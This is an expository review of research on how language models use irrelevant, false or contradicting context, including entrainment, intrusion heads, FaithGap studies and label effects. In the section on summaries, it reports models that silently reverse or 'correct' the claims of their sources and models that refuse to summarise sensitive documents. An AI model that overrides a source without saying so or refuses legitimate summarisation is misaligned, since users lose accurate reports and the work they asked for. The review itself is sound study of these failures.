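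Most of that range comes from differences between the models. The three kinds of addition changed between 8.3 and 9.7 per cent of outcomes for Qwen3.8-27B, and between 30.6 and 31.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. If the models were responding to the content of the additions, a paraphrased symptom and a piece of irrelevant text should have had different effects. The similar rates suggest that the models were responding to the presence of extra text, or that much of the change was ordinary variation between runs. The study gives no figure for reruns without added text, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

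The way the study counts changes also raises the rates. It counts an outcome as changed if the model names a different diagnosis, but also if the model names one in only one of the two runs. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to name a diagnosis in about 60 per cent of ordinary cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about 39 per cent, and these two models had the highest rates of change. When a model is close to naming a diagnosis, a small change in the input can be enough to make it do so, and the first diagnosis it gives ends the case.

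The researchers then added a system that looked up medical knowledge and used a separate call to the same model to check each diagnosis before submission. With this system, the irrelevant additions changed only 1.1 to 3.8 per cent of outcomes. This also suggests that much of the instability came from the decision to commit to a diagnosis, although the extra knowledge probably helped too.

When the researchers reassigned the letters A to J among the ten possible diagnoses, 9.7 to 28.8 per cent of outcomes changed, even though the diagnoses and the evidence stayed the same.

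### Words copied from the context

*Contextual entrainment* is the rise in a word's probability merely because the word has appeared in the context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues introduced the term in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). They gave models an unfinished sentence such as "Greece is located on the continent of" and put other text in front of it. Both "Japan is in Asia" and the single word "Asia" made the models more likely to continue with "Asia". When the text in front was a random word such as "Promotion", that word also became more likely to come next, although it makes no sense there.

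The probability of the copied word could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started very low. A word that goes from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 will still almost never appear. Entrainment changes the output mainly when the copied word was already a plausible continuation, as "Asia" is for a question about continents.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". Researchers who corrupt well-known facts should therefore expect more copying from the corrupted version than from the original. This shouldn't affect Aldermere, since no model has learned what colour its town hall is.

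Irrelevant text can also help. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia was added before the prompt, the top continuations became "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it shows what kind of answer the writer wants.

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the finding to whole sentences, using 26 models. Reading "Paris is part of France" made a model more likely to repeat that entire sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect also appeared in answers that models wrote freely. After a true sentence about another subject, accuracy fell from 79 to 45 per cent for the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to continue text, and from 79 to 73 per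 cent for the version trained to follow instructions. False statements such as "Tokyo is part of France" lowered accuracy further, but they contradict the central fact, so that result isn't evidence about irrelevant text.

Larger models copied somewhat less. On a set of opinion questions, the smallest Qwen3 model made each token of a sentence from the context about 50 times as likely, on average, as it would have been otherwise, and the largest made it about 29 times as likely. But in larger models, the context had more effect on sentences that didn't appear in it. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic and style and carry these into what they write. If so, a larger model may repeat fewer words from an irrelevant fact and still write somewhat differently because of it.

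A model's own earlier replies are also part of its context. In the medical study, each request included a record of the model's past decisions, mostly a long series of "wait". When the researchers showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash only its last two decisions but kept all the patient's evidence, the share of cases it never diagnosed fell from 39.5 to 1 per cent. Feng and colleagues didn't test for entrainment, but copying is a plausible explanation. Copying may also be one reason saved memories affect unrelated tasks.

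Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to particular *attention heads*, components in each layer of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is working. They attached an on-off switch to every head and trained the switches to reduce copying while turning off as few heads as possible. Turning off 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, depending on the kind of fact, brought the model's output close to what it would have been without the distracting text.

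They thought that different kinds of fact mostly relied on different heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) found more overlap. It tested true but irrelevant facts of 19 kinds, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China's capital, and searches on different kinds found many of the same heads. The added facts weakened the model's preference for the correct answer over the copied word. Turning off 80 heads chosen using a mixture of kinds recovered, on average, 146 per cent of that loss, which left the preference stronger than it had been without the added fact. Liu and Chu's results were more modest. Turning off a shared 2 to 4 per cent of the heads roughly halved the copying of sentences, but lowered accuracy on questions with no added text by about two points.

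### When the correct answer loses support

Copying can't easily explain the results of the experiment with nonsense. Random strings of letters share almost nothing with the questions or the answers, so making those strings more likely shouldn't favour one answer over another. Something besides copying must also affect the correct answer.

*The Intrusion Pathway*, from November 2026, examines this directly. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, and the scores determine the probabilities. For "The capital of Germany is", the study lists how different sentences placed in front change the score for "Berlin":

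| Added text | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the score of "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds against any word whose score stays the same fall to a tenth of what they were. In this example, a sentence about computers lowered the score of the correct answer almost as much as a direct contradiction did, but only the contradiction made "Munich" a likely alternative.

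The researchers first checked for the obvious failures and found none. The information the network associates with Germany was still present after the sentence about computers. The attention heads that select an answer of the right kind, such as a city in a sentence about capitals, gave almost no attention to the irrelevant text.

They then searched for heads whose behaviour went along with the loss. For each head $h$, they calculated

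$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \,\max\left(0,\; g_i - g'_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention the head pays to the irrelevant text in example $i$, $g_i$ is its direct contribution to the correct answer's score without that text, and $g'_i$ is the same contribution with it. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the correct answer less when that text is there. The researchers called the top scorers *intrusion heads*.

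The chosen heads are guaranteed to show a loss of support on the examples used to choose them. The next steps are more informative because they used new examples or measured something that the score leaves out. The researchers divided each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words like "computers" but had almost no effect on "Berlin". The loss came from the other part, because the heads were passing on less support from the question itself.

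To test whether these heads lowered the score, the researchers replaced the output of the top twenty with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. After short irrelevant sentences, this recovered 24 per cent of the lost score in Llama 3.1 8B and 18 per cent in Mistral 7B, compared with 2 and 4 per cent for randomly chosen heads. In GPT-2 XL, a much older model, it recovered 93 per cent. The heads therefore cause some of the loss, but in Llama and Mistral, which are more capable than GPT-2 XL, most of it arises elsewhere. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, because short irrelevant sentences *raised* its average score for the correct answer.

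A more practical repair stops the heads from attending to the context when the model produces its answer. The researchers did this with about ten heads per model, roughly 1 per cent of the total, leaving out heads that also read useful evidence. On four sets of harder questions, the repair recovered an average of 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. The average may be closer to half, because recovery on one of the sets, PubMedQA, is 63 per cent in the main results but 45 per cent in an appendix that compares the interventions under matching conditions.

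The repair raised accuracy only in some conditions. On questions that require two Wikipedia passages, adding eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered Llama's accuracy from 68 to 18 per cent, and the repair raised it to 47. When four were added, accuracy was 44 per cent with or without the repair.

Intrusion heads and the heads that cause copying are mostly different. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top twenty intrusion heads included none of the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues had linked to entrainment for capital cities. Twenty heads picked at random would also miss all 36 about half the time, so the result doesn't rule out that some heads do both. But if the two groups were the same, many of the top twenty would be among the 36.

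Much about these heads is still unexplained. The most natural explanation is that irrelevant text draws attention away from the question. This fits GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 fairly well, but in Llama and Mistral nearly all the diverted attention came from a marker at the start of the text, and very little from the words that specify what the question asks for. It is also unclear why blocking these heads works so well on long questions, when it did little on the simple factual sentences used to find them. On those sentences, short irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's score in Llama by about 1.5, and blocking ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. The main tests used models of about seven or eight billion parameters without instruction training, so the same heads may matter less in the models people use today.

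### What this means for the town hall

The experiments above mostly *add* irrelevant text, whereas the test on Aldermere's file *replaces* some. Changing the town hall from yellow to green keeps the file the same length, and both versions have a sentence about the town hall, so any effect of having that sentence is present in both. The peripheral shift should therefore be smaller than the effects of adding text, but probably not zero, because the two words can still affect the output differently. The researcher can average the results over several colours so that the peripheral shift doesn't depend on the particular word "green".

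She should also check how consistently the model gives the same advice on the unchanged file. If it recommends the wall in 11 of 20 runs, a new colour could change the recommendation even if the model doesn't treat colour as a reason for or against a wall. A large shift after a peripheral change in one such file is weak evidence of how the model reads files in general.

Copying is the more serious problem for interpretation. Suppose the new advice ends, "The council could present the plan at the green town hall." The model has repeated the edited colour, which increases the peripheral shift, but this isn't evidence that it used the colour in its reasoning.

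A model can also copy a central fact without reasoning from it, which is easier to mistake for good use of evidence. After the river level changes to 3.1 metres, which keeps the river within its banks, the model might write, "The river peaked at 3.1 metres last spring, so the town needs a wall." It has copied the new number but kept the old conclusion. Because advice about a flood wall will mention the river far more often than the colour of the town hall, copying alone can produce a positive relevance contrast in a model that never reasons from the river level.

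The researcher can remove most of this effect before measuring any distances by replacing both "5.2 metres" and "3.1 metres" with one placeholder throughout the outputs, and both "yellow" and "green" with another. If the central shift then falls to the noise floor, the model was only repeating the number. If the shift stays large, something else in the advice has changed, and she can check whether it is the recommendation.

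## When does a model override a central fact, and when does it accept a false one?

No model's training data included the level of Aldermere's river, so a file that gives it as 3.1 metres doesn't contradict anything the model learned. But many central facts are public. If a file dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a model trained on texts about the Thirty Years' War has already learned a different date. It can use the file's date, use the one it learned, or point out that the two disagree. Its response depends largely on how well it learned the fact and on what the user has asked it to write.

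### How firmly the model remembers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured *memory strength* by asking a model the same question in seven different wordings, with no document to consult. Asked who sings the Christmas song "Mary Did You Know", for example, Llama 2 7B named Mark Lowry for several wordings and Brandy Clark for another. The researchers sorted matching answers into groups. If $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$, the memory strength $M$ for that question is

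$$M = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Seven matching answers give 0, the highest possible value. Six matching answers and one different answer give about −0.41, and seven different answers give about −1.95. Because the formula measures only consistency, a model that always gives the same wrong answer also counts as having a strong memory.

The researchers then showed each model a sentence that contradicted its answer. If a model had said that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, the sentence might put the number at 15. The model could choose its old answer, the new one or "uncertain". All six models kept their old answer more often on questions where their memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its old answer on 50 per cent of questions in a set mostly about well-known subjects, but on only 13 per cent in a set with many obscure ones.

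Memory strength doesn't predict which *model* will keep its old answers. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six models, yet it kept its old answer on 26 per cent of the questions about well-known subjects. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but kept its old answer on only 2 per cent of these questions and chose "uncertain" on 42 per cent.

GPT-4 also gave its old answer much less often when the contradiction was repeated. The share of old answers fell from 50 to 20 per cent when the contradicting sentence appeared twice, and to 11 per cent when the researchers instead added two paraphrases of it. Repeating a statement adds no evidence for it, so GPT-4 probably had not assessed the single sentence and rejected it as false.

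### Two benchmarks from 2024

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether the size of an error matters. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in the accompanying text by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names to varying degrees, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Models followed the text less often when it departed further from their own answer, and when they had been more confident in that answer. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, the chance that it followed the text fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

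GPT-4o followed the text in 60.8 per cent of cases where the text was wrong and its own answer was right, compared with 31.3 per cent for Claude Opus. Both models followed the text about 90 per cent of the time when the text was right and their own answer was wrong. Claude Opus therefore resisted false evidence more often than GPT-4o, while accepting true evidence about as often.

GPT-4o produced a similar figure on FaithEval, the benchmark with the passage about magnetic wood. Without any passage, it answered 96.3 per cent of the science questions correctly. When given a false passage and told to use only that passage, it gave the passage's answer in 47.5 per cent of cases. Ming and colleagues report that people gave the passage's answer on 95 per cent of a sample, and that larger models did not consistently do so more often than smaller ones.

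GPT-4o followed false text roughly half the time on both benchmarks. Following the text lowers its score on ClashEval, where the true answer is scored as correct, but raises its score on FaithEval, where the instructions are to give the answer in the passage.

The effect of error size is another reason to keep corruptions plausible. If the researcher changed Aldermere's river level from 5.2 metres to 520, a model might reasonably treat the number as a typing mistake.

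### Summaries of claims that the model rejects

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. The documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim, which the model should accept in one version (the confirming document) and reject in the other (the opposing document). Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The *FaithGap* is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

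$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{confirming}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing})$$

The tests covered 22 model versions, including some saved partway through training. Every version had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised only 66.7 per cent of the opposing documents faithfully. There was almost no gap on political, moral and open scientific questions, where a model has no settled answer, so a model apparently needs a firm belief before it overrides a source.

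Much of the gap appeared during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. For Tülu 3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points before this stage and 31.2 after it. On the most sensitive documents, such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 per cent. In 46.9 per cent of cases, the model now stated the opposite of the source without any sign that it had done so.

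Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. To test this, they rebuilt the pairs to favor the faithful summary, and the gap in a model they trained fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing the safety-related training data reduced the gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved on sensitive claims but fell slightly on ordinary facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore explains only part of the gap.

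The paper's subtitle describes models that "silently override" their sources, which fits Tülu better than Claude. On the sensitive documents, Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary in 46.6 per cent of cases and reversed the claim in only 1.3 per cent. A refusal may be unhelpful, but the user can see it. The FaithGap counts both refusals and reversals as failures.

Silent reversal also seems to depend on how the document is written. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, between 37.2 and 45.7 per cent of the summaries were unfaithful. But only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim, counting a second round with written reasoning. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, for example by replacing "confirmed" with "claims", which is arguably more accurate for an anonymous post.

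Models also correct sources on harmless subjects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia passages, then had models summarise them, rephrase them or answer questions about them. As an illustration, they describe a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary places him in China's Spring and Autumn period instead, so a teacher who reads only the summary never learns about the mistake. Larger models corrected the source more often, although corrections were uncommon in some settings.

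Pilot tests for the same study suggested that models correct names central to a passage's theme more often than peripheral ones. This would weaken the relevance contrast, because restoring the original central fact but not the peripheral one shrinks only the central shift.

### A study that found almost no effect

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data*, gave models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. The models had to write the facts out as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Some lists were true, some had real names, dates or places swapped for others of the same type, and some contained invented names, dates or places. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Sentences from true lists averaged 4.49.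 The penalty was only 0.049 for swapped facts and 0.030 for invented ones.

Models sometimes corrected a false fact, but too rarely to affect the averages much. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the correct year, 1620.

These results look hard to reconcile with a gap of 32 points. The two experiments differed in almost every respect, however:

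| | Emergent Unfaithfulness | Disbelieved input data |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A report of a large study | One to nine bare facts |
| Claims | Misinformation, social bias, false facts and mathematics, open questions | Local Czech and Slovak facts |
| Task | Summarise the document | Write the facts out as sentences |
| Models | Open and commercial | Open only |
| Measure | Share of faithful summaries | Average score from 1 to 5 |
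| Effect of disbelief | 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points | 0.049 and 0.030 points |

Some of the difference comes from the units. An average loss of 0.049 could mean that about one output in 80 fell from the highest score to the lowest, or that one in 20 (5 per cent) lost a single point. The latter rate is close to the smallest FaithGap.

The choice of claims probably matters most. The models knew little about these Czech and Slovak subjects. When asked to label each list as true, swapped or invented, the best model was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The results on memory strength suggest that a model should usually follow the input when it knows so little. The facts were also harmless. Zahraei and colleagues provide a fairer comparison from a version of their test in which open models answered a question about each document. The gap in that version averaged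 30.6 points on sensitive claims but only 9.5 on false facts and mathematics.

Weak memory can't be the whole explanation, though. When Kochelka and colleagues grouped the lists by the models' own labels, the largest models wrote out the lists they had labelled swapped almost as faithfully as those they had labelled true, scoring 4.92 and 4.94. Still, picking one of three labels is weaker evidence of belief than giving the same answer seven times.

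The task left the models little room to do otherwise. To write a summary, a model must decide what to say and how strongly to say it, whereas to state an album's release date it needs only the album and the date. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to copy each document's conclusion nearly word for word, most open models had their smallest gaps. But Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study, so an experiment limited to open models could easily miss the strongest cases.

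The judges matter a great deal for the Czech and Slovak data, but less for the size of the FaithGap. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty for swapped facts was 0.177, more than three times the penalty with Kimi. DeepSeek agreed much less well with people, scoring 0.35 on a measure of agreement where Kimi scored 0.71. But even Kimi favoured true facts. In a sample that people had also graded, Kimi scored true lists 0.35 points higher than the people did, but swapped lists only 0.16 higher. This difference of 0.19 is larger than the penalty, so the penalty could come entirely from the judge. Zahraei and colleagues also relied on one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, but it agreed closely with people about which summaries were faithful. A similar bias might add a few points to a FaithGap, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of 30 points, because a reversed claim or a refusal is easy to recognise.

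Nobody has yet tested the same claims in both tasks. For now, the most likely explanation is that models override a source when they treat its claim as clearly false, especially when training has also discouraged them from repeating it. They mostly repeat other doubtful facts as given.

### Trial evidence for absurd treatments

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* that models mostly accept medical evidence that favours a poison, which they should reject if that explanation were complete. The dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about real treatments and the clinical trials that answer them. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models then had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower, the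 same or uncertain with the treatment compared with the alternative.

When given the trials, the models generally gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment, whereas they were more likely to choose "uncertain" without them. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points compared with the original questions. In up to 80 per cent of responses about toxic treatments, the written reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong. One response included the objection that nobody would use cocaine to treat HIV. In another, the model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material, and in a third it simply set out to subtract the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's.

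Repetition may be part of the cause, as it was for GPT-4. Mo and colleagues tracked how Qwen2.5 7B internally represented the word "toaster" as it read a set of altered trials. The representation resembled those of ordinary objects at first, then those of medical treatments after about six mentions. This result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that the model's knowledge about toasters was active at first and then lost its influence.

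Some of these acceptances were reasonable. The questions begin "Given these studies", so they are about what the studies found. New drugs have unfamiliar names, so a model has no reason to doubt a trial of blirbex. The multiple-choice format had no option for saying that a result was clear but couldn't be genuine. But the models rarely wrote this in the rationale they gave with each choice, or in a separate run where they answered in their own words.

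Models resist health misinformation in a summary but accept a trial of mustard gas, possibly because of what their training data contains. The data probably includes many rebuttals of common health myths, but nobody has needed to rebut the claim that mustard gas lowers blood pressure, so a model has to infer that the claim is absurd. This would also explain why larger errors met more resistance in ClashEval, where the model could often compare the text with a dose or name learned in training. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is still a guess.

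### When the fact comes midway through the reasoning

The evidence so far mostly concerned facts that were the answer or the main claim. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested facts that a model needs for an intermediate step. To say where the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister was born, for example, a model must first know who the Prime Minister is. The paper's benchmark, TRACK, has 500 such encyclopaedic questions, 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematical problems.

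Each model first answered a question about every underlying fact ten times. If its most common answer was wrong, the prompt included the correct fact. The supplied facts are true and the model's memory is wrong or empty, so there is no good reason for the model to override them. The strictest score requires a correct final answer and reasoning that agrees with every necessary fact.

On the encyclopaedic questions, adding the missing facts raised this score from 4.5 to 83.6 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B and from 22.9 to 70.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 3.2 11B hardly improved, from 12.5 to 13.1 per cent. On the programming tasks, GPT-4.1 mini gained less than one point. It may have accepted the facts anyway, since a program can use every function correctly and still not work.

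Feng and colleagues report that adding correct facts can make a model perform worse. When the prompt contained only the facts missing for one question and the model answered without extended reasoning, any falls in score were small and within the margins of error. Scores fell most clearly when the prompt also contained facts for other questions. With the facts for 500 questions, Qwen3 1.7B's score on the encyclopaedic questions fell from 83.6 to 22.2 per cent, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 70.8. Qwen had readily accepted the central facts when they appeared alone, so its problem was finding them among hundreds of peripheral ones.

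A model can also override a fact and still give the right final answer. For example, a model that names the previous Prime Minister may still give the right birthplace for the current Prime Minister's spouse if both spouses come from the same town. GPT-4.1 mini answered 93.7 per cent of the encyclopaedic questions correctly, but its reasoning agreed with all the necessary facts in only 71.5 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining answers may have left a step out of the written reasoning, and others were probably lucky. For questions like these, a researcher who compares only final answers can mistake an ignored correction for an accepted one.

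### What should the model do?

A benchmark that checks only whether the final answer is true rewards models for silently correcting their sources, though nobody in these studies argues that they should. There is a reasonable case for silent correction, since someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug wants the right dose, whatever the retrieved page states. But the reader can't tell a good correction from a bad one, and even a good correction hides the error in the source. A pharmacist who receives the right dose won't discover that the hospital's reference sheet contains the wrong one.

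The main argument for following the source is that many tasks require the model to report the source as written. Li and colleagues, who studied the corrected Wikipedia passages, point to law, medicine and research, where people may need to analyse a source's errors. Sources are also often more up to date than the model, so a model that always relied on its memory would keep naming the previous Prime Minister. The trial of mustard gas is the obvious objection to following the source. Mo and colleagues don't propose a general rule, but they suggest that a model should question improbable evidence, as a doctor would.

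A model can avoid both problems by reporting what the source states and adding separately that it disagrees. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful, and it lets the reader judge both the source and the objection. This only works if the model notices the conflict and acts on it. When Mo and colleagues had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, the models that received the warnings still tended to follow the evidence. Frequent objections would also be easy to ignore, and a strict instruction to stick to the source can make a model leave out useful ones.

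When a model writes a summary, extract or report, the best policy is to follow the source and flag any serious conflict, because the reader loses nothing. Requests for advice are different, because the model has to decide which fact to act on. If a patient's file gives a weight of 700 kilograms, a note of doubt is enough in a summary, but not when the model uses that weight to calculate a dose.

Semantic shift alone doesn't show which of these responses a model gave. As with the exam articles, a small shift may mean that the model read the new fact and rejected it, and a refusal can produce as large a shift as acceptance. When a corruption contradicts public knowledge, the researcher should also record whether each output followed the new fact, followed it but added a warning, restored the old one, or declined to answer.

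### Weighing the source by how often it is right

If the user simply wants the true answer, the model has to choose between the document and its memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for this choice can work everywhere. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that are right, $S(1)$ a rule's average score on right documents and $S(0)$ its average score on wrong ones. Its overall score is

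$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

In their experiments, the score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. With Qwen3.5 35B, methods that mostly followed the document scored between 64 and 72 when it was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Methods that relied on memory avoided most of those losses but gave up much of the benefit of correct documents. Which approach is better depends on $\pi$, and a model can't determine $\pi$ from a single document.

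A model cannot tell whether a document or its own memory is wrong by measuring how strongly they disagree, because the disagreement is just as large in either case. One method gives the document more weight the more the document changes the model's prediction. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly by itself, this method gave a wrong answer for 70 per cent of the wrong documents, compared with 20 per cent without it.

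Pham Van and Tran therefore let the user state $\pi$ as a prior, an estimate made before seeing the document. Their system first has the model write down what it knows in six separate runs. It uses how often a statement recurs, which resembles memory strength, as one sign of the statement's reliability. A small trained program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts the answers from the document to fit the user's prior.

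The program learned from data in which one document in four was right, or odds of 1 to 3. If it gives the document's answer a probability of 50 per cent, the odds are even. When the user states that 90 per cent of the documents are right, or 9 to 1, the adjustment multiplies the even odds by 9 ÷ ⅓ = 27, and the probability rises to 96 per cent. When the user states 5 per cent, the probability falls to 14 per cent. The system gives an answer only if its probability is above 50 per cent.

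When the researchers set the prior to the true share, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, while the best existing method scored 29.4. It did much worse where the model had little relevant knowledge. On housing law questions, it scored 2.0 with Qwen, while ordinary reading scored 11.4. On ClashEval, where 89 per cent of the test documents were wrong, it scored −29.1 with Llama, while a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer scored −9.5.

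The proposal is most useful where someone can estimate the prior. A hospital could do this by checking a sample of its records for errors. It is harder for web search, because a government website and a satirical article need very different priors. The prior also helps only with deciding what is true. A summary of the student essay about Confucius should still mention the Civil War, however unreliable student essays are.

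## Do labels and instructions decide whether text counts as evidence?

Users more often put a heading such as "Reference:" above a document, or tell the model to use only the facts provided, than say what share of the documents is right. These cues can greatly change how much a model relies on the same text. But models don't reliably follow them, and labels have much less effect when the text reads like an ordinary document.

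### The same sentence under different labels

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Before each question they put a sentence stating a wrong answer, such as "The answer is (A). Store of value." They picked the wrong option at random, then changed only the label in front of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose that option. The labels varied between models, so some cells are empty.

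| Label | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| "Reference:" | 80.2 | – | – | – |
| "Evidence:" | 71.6 | – | – | – |
| "Note:" | – | 73.6 | – | 88.0 |
| "Hint:" | – | – | 89.0 | – |
| "Zorple:" (a made-up word) | – | – | – | 88.4 |
| No label | 72.4 | 44.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
| "Example:" | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 32.0 |
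| *Correct answers without the sentence* | *85.4* | *77.4* | *42.0* | *29.4* |

"Example:" had the lowest rate in every model. The gap between its rate and the highest label's rate ranged from 56 percentage points for Llama to 84 for GPT-5.5. On 421 questions, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:", and the reverse never happened.

Most of the range across labels arose because "Example:" made the sentence much less persuasive, not because "Evidence:" made it more so. The sentence was already persuasive without a label. GPT-5.5 followed it about as often with no label as with "Evidence:", and Llama followed it most often under a word with no meaning. It is sensible to discount the sentence after "Example:", since "Example: The answer is (A)" looks like an illustration of how to format a reply. "Instruction: The answer is (A)" looks like an order to choose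 A, so a model that chooses A may be obeying the user without believing the sentence.

A label that names a source can matter more in other formats. When Zhu and colleagues removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in 15.2 per cent of cases with no label and in 76.0 per cent with the label "Reference:".

The label still mattered when the prompt ended with an instruction to answer based on "the reference above". With that instruction, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer in 99.6 per cent of cases under "Reference:" but in only 26.8 per cent under "Example:". Putting the "Reference:" sentence inside an "Example:" label cut the rate from 82.6 to 28.2 per cent, so the model wasn't simply reacting to the word "Reference".

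The label had much less effect when the sentence was less direct. With the wording "A background passage states that the answer is (A)", GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option in 39.4 per cent of cases under "Reference:" and 23.2 per cent under "Example:". The gap was 16 points, compared with 69 for the more direct wording. On arithmetic word problems, the same model never adopted the wrong answer from a supposed earlier solution, probably because it worked out the answer itself.

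In the Aldermere test, the researcher should therefore use the same label for every version of the file and report that label. If the file appeared under "Example:", the model might treat the town as an illustration and write generic advice, which would make the central shift small. The label experiment can't show whether the peripheral shift would shrink too, because it manipulated only a statement of the answer.

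### "Using only the provided facts"

A single instruction can tell a model how to treat all the text it is given. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compared two instructions across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strict one told the model to answer "using only the provided facts", and the permissive one told it to combine those facts with its own knowledge. Each of the 125 questions came with about 50 short facts, such as the country where a university is located, from the public database Wikidata. Canedo built each set around the chain of facts that leads to the answer.

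In the "wrong facts" condition, the model received the facts collected for a different question. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not tested |

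The permissive score of 0.231 combines two very different groups of questions. When given the wrong facts, models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any facts, and 0.006 on the rest. The wrong facts were true statements about something else. They were not chosen to contradict the answer and could hardly supply it, so the 0.551 came from the models' memory. On the other questions, the models had no answer in memory or in the prompt.

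The 0.551 figure therefore shouldn't be read as resistance to false evidence. It does show that permission to use memory helps little with a private file. If Aldermere's file lacked the river level, every model would be in the same position as the group that scored 0.006.

Canedo attributes the near-zero score under the strict instruction to models declining to answer. This seems to conflict with another of the study's conclusions, that models don't detect wrong facts. A model that declines has apparently detected that the facts don't answer the question, which is useful even if it doesn't detect that it was given the wrong set.

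The study also comes close to the full test with central and peripheral facts, although it replaces facts instead of contradicting them. In another experiment, four models answered under the strict instruction. Canedo kept the chain but replaced all the other facts, about half of the set, with facts about an unrelated subject, and the average score changed by only 0.003. When Canedo replaced the chain as well, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Measured by accuracy, the models therefore depended almost entirely on the central facts. But as in the experiment with nonsense text, individual answers could have changed in opposite directions while the average stayed steady.

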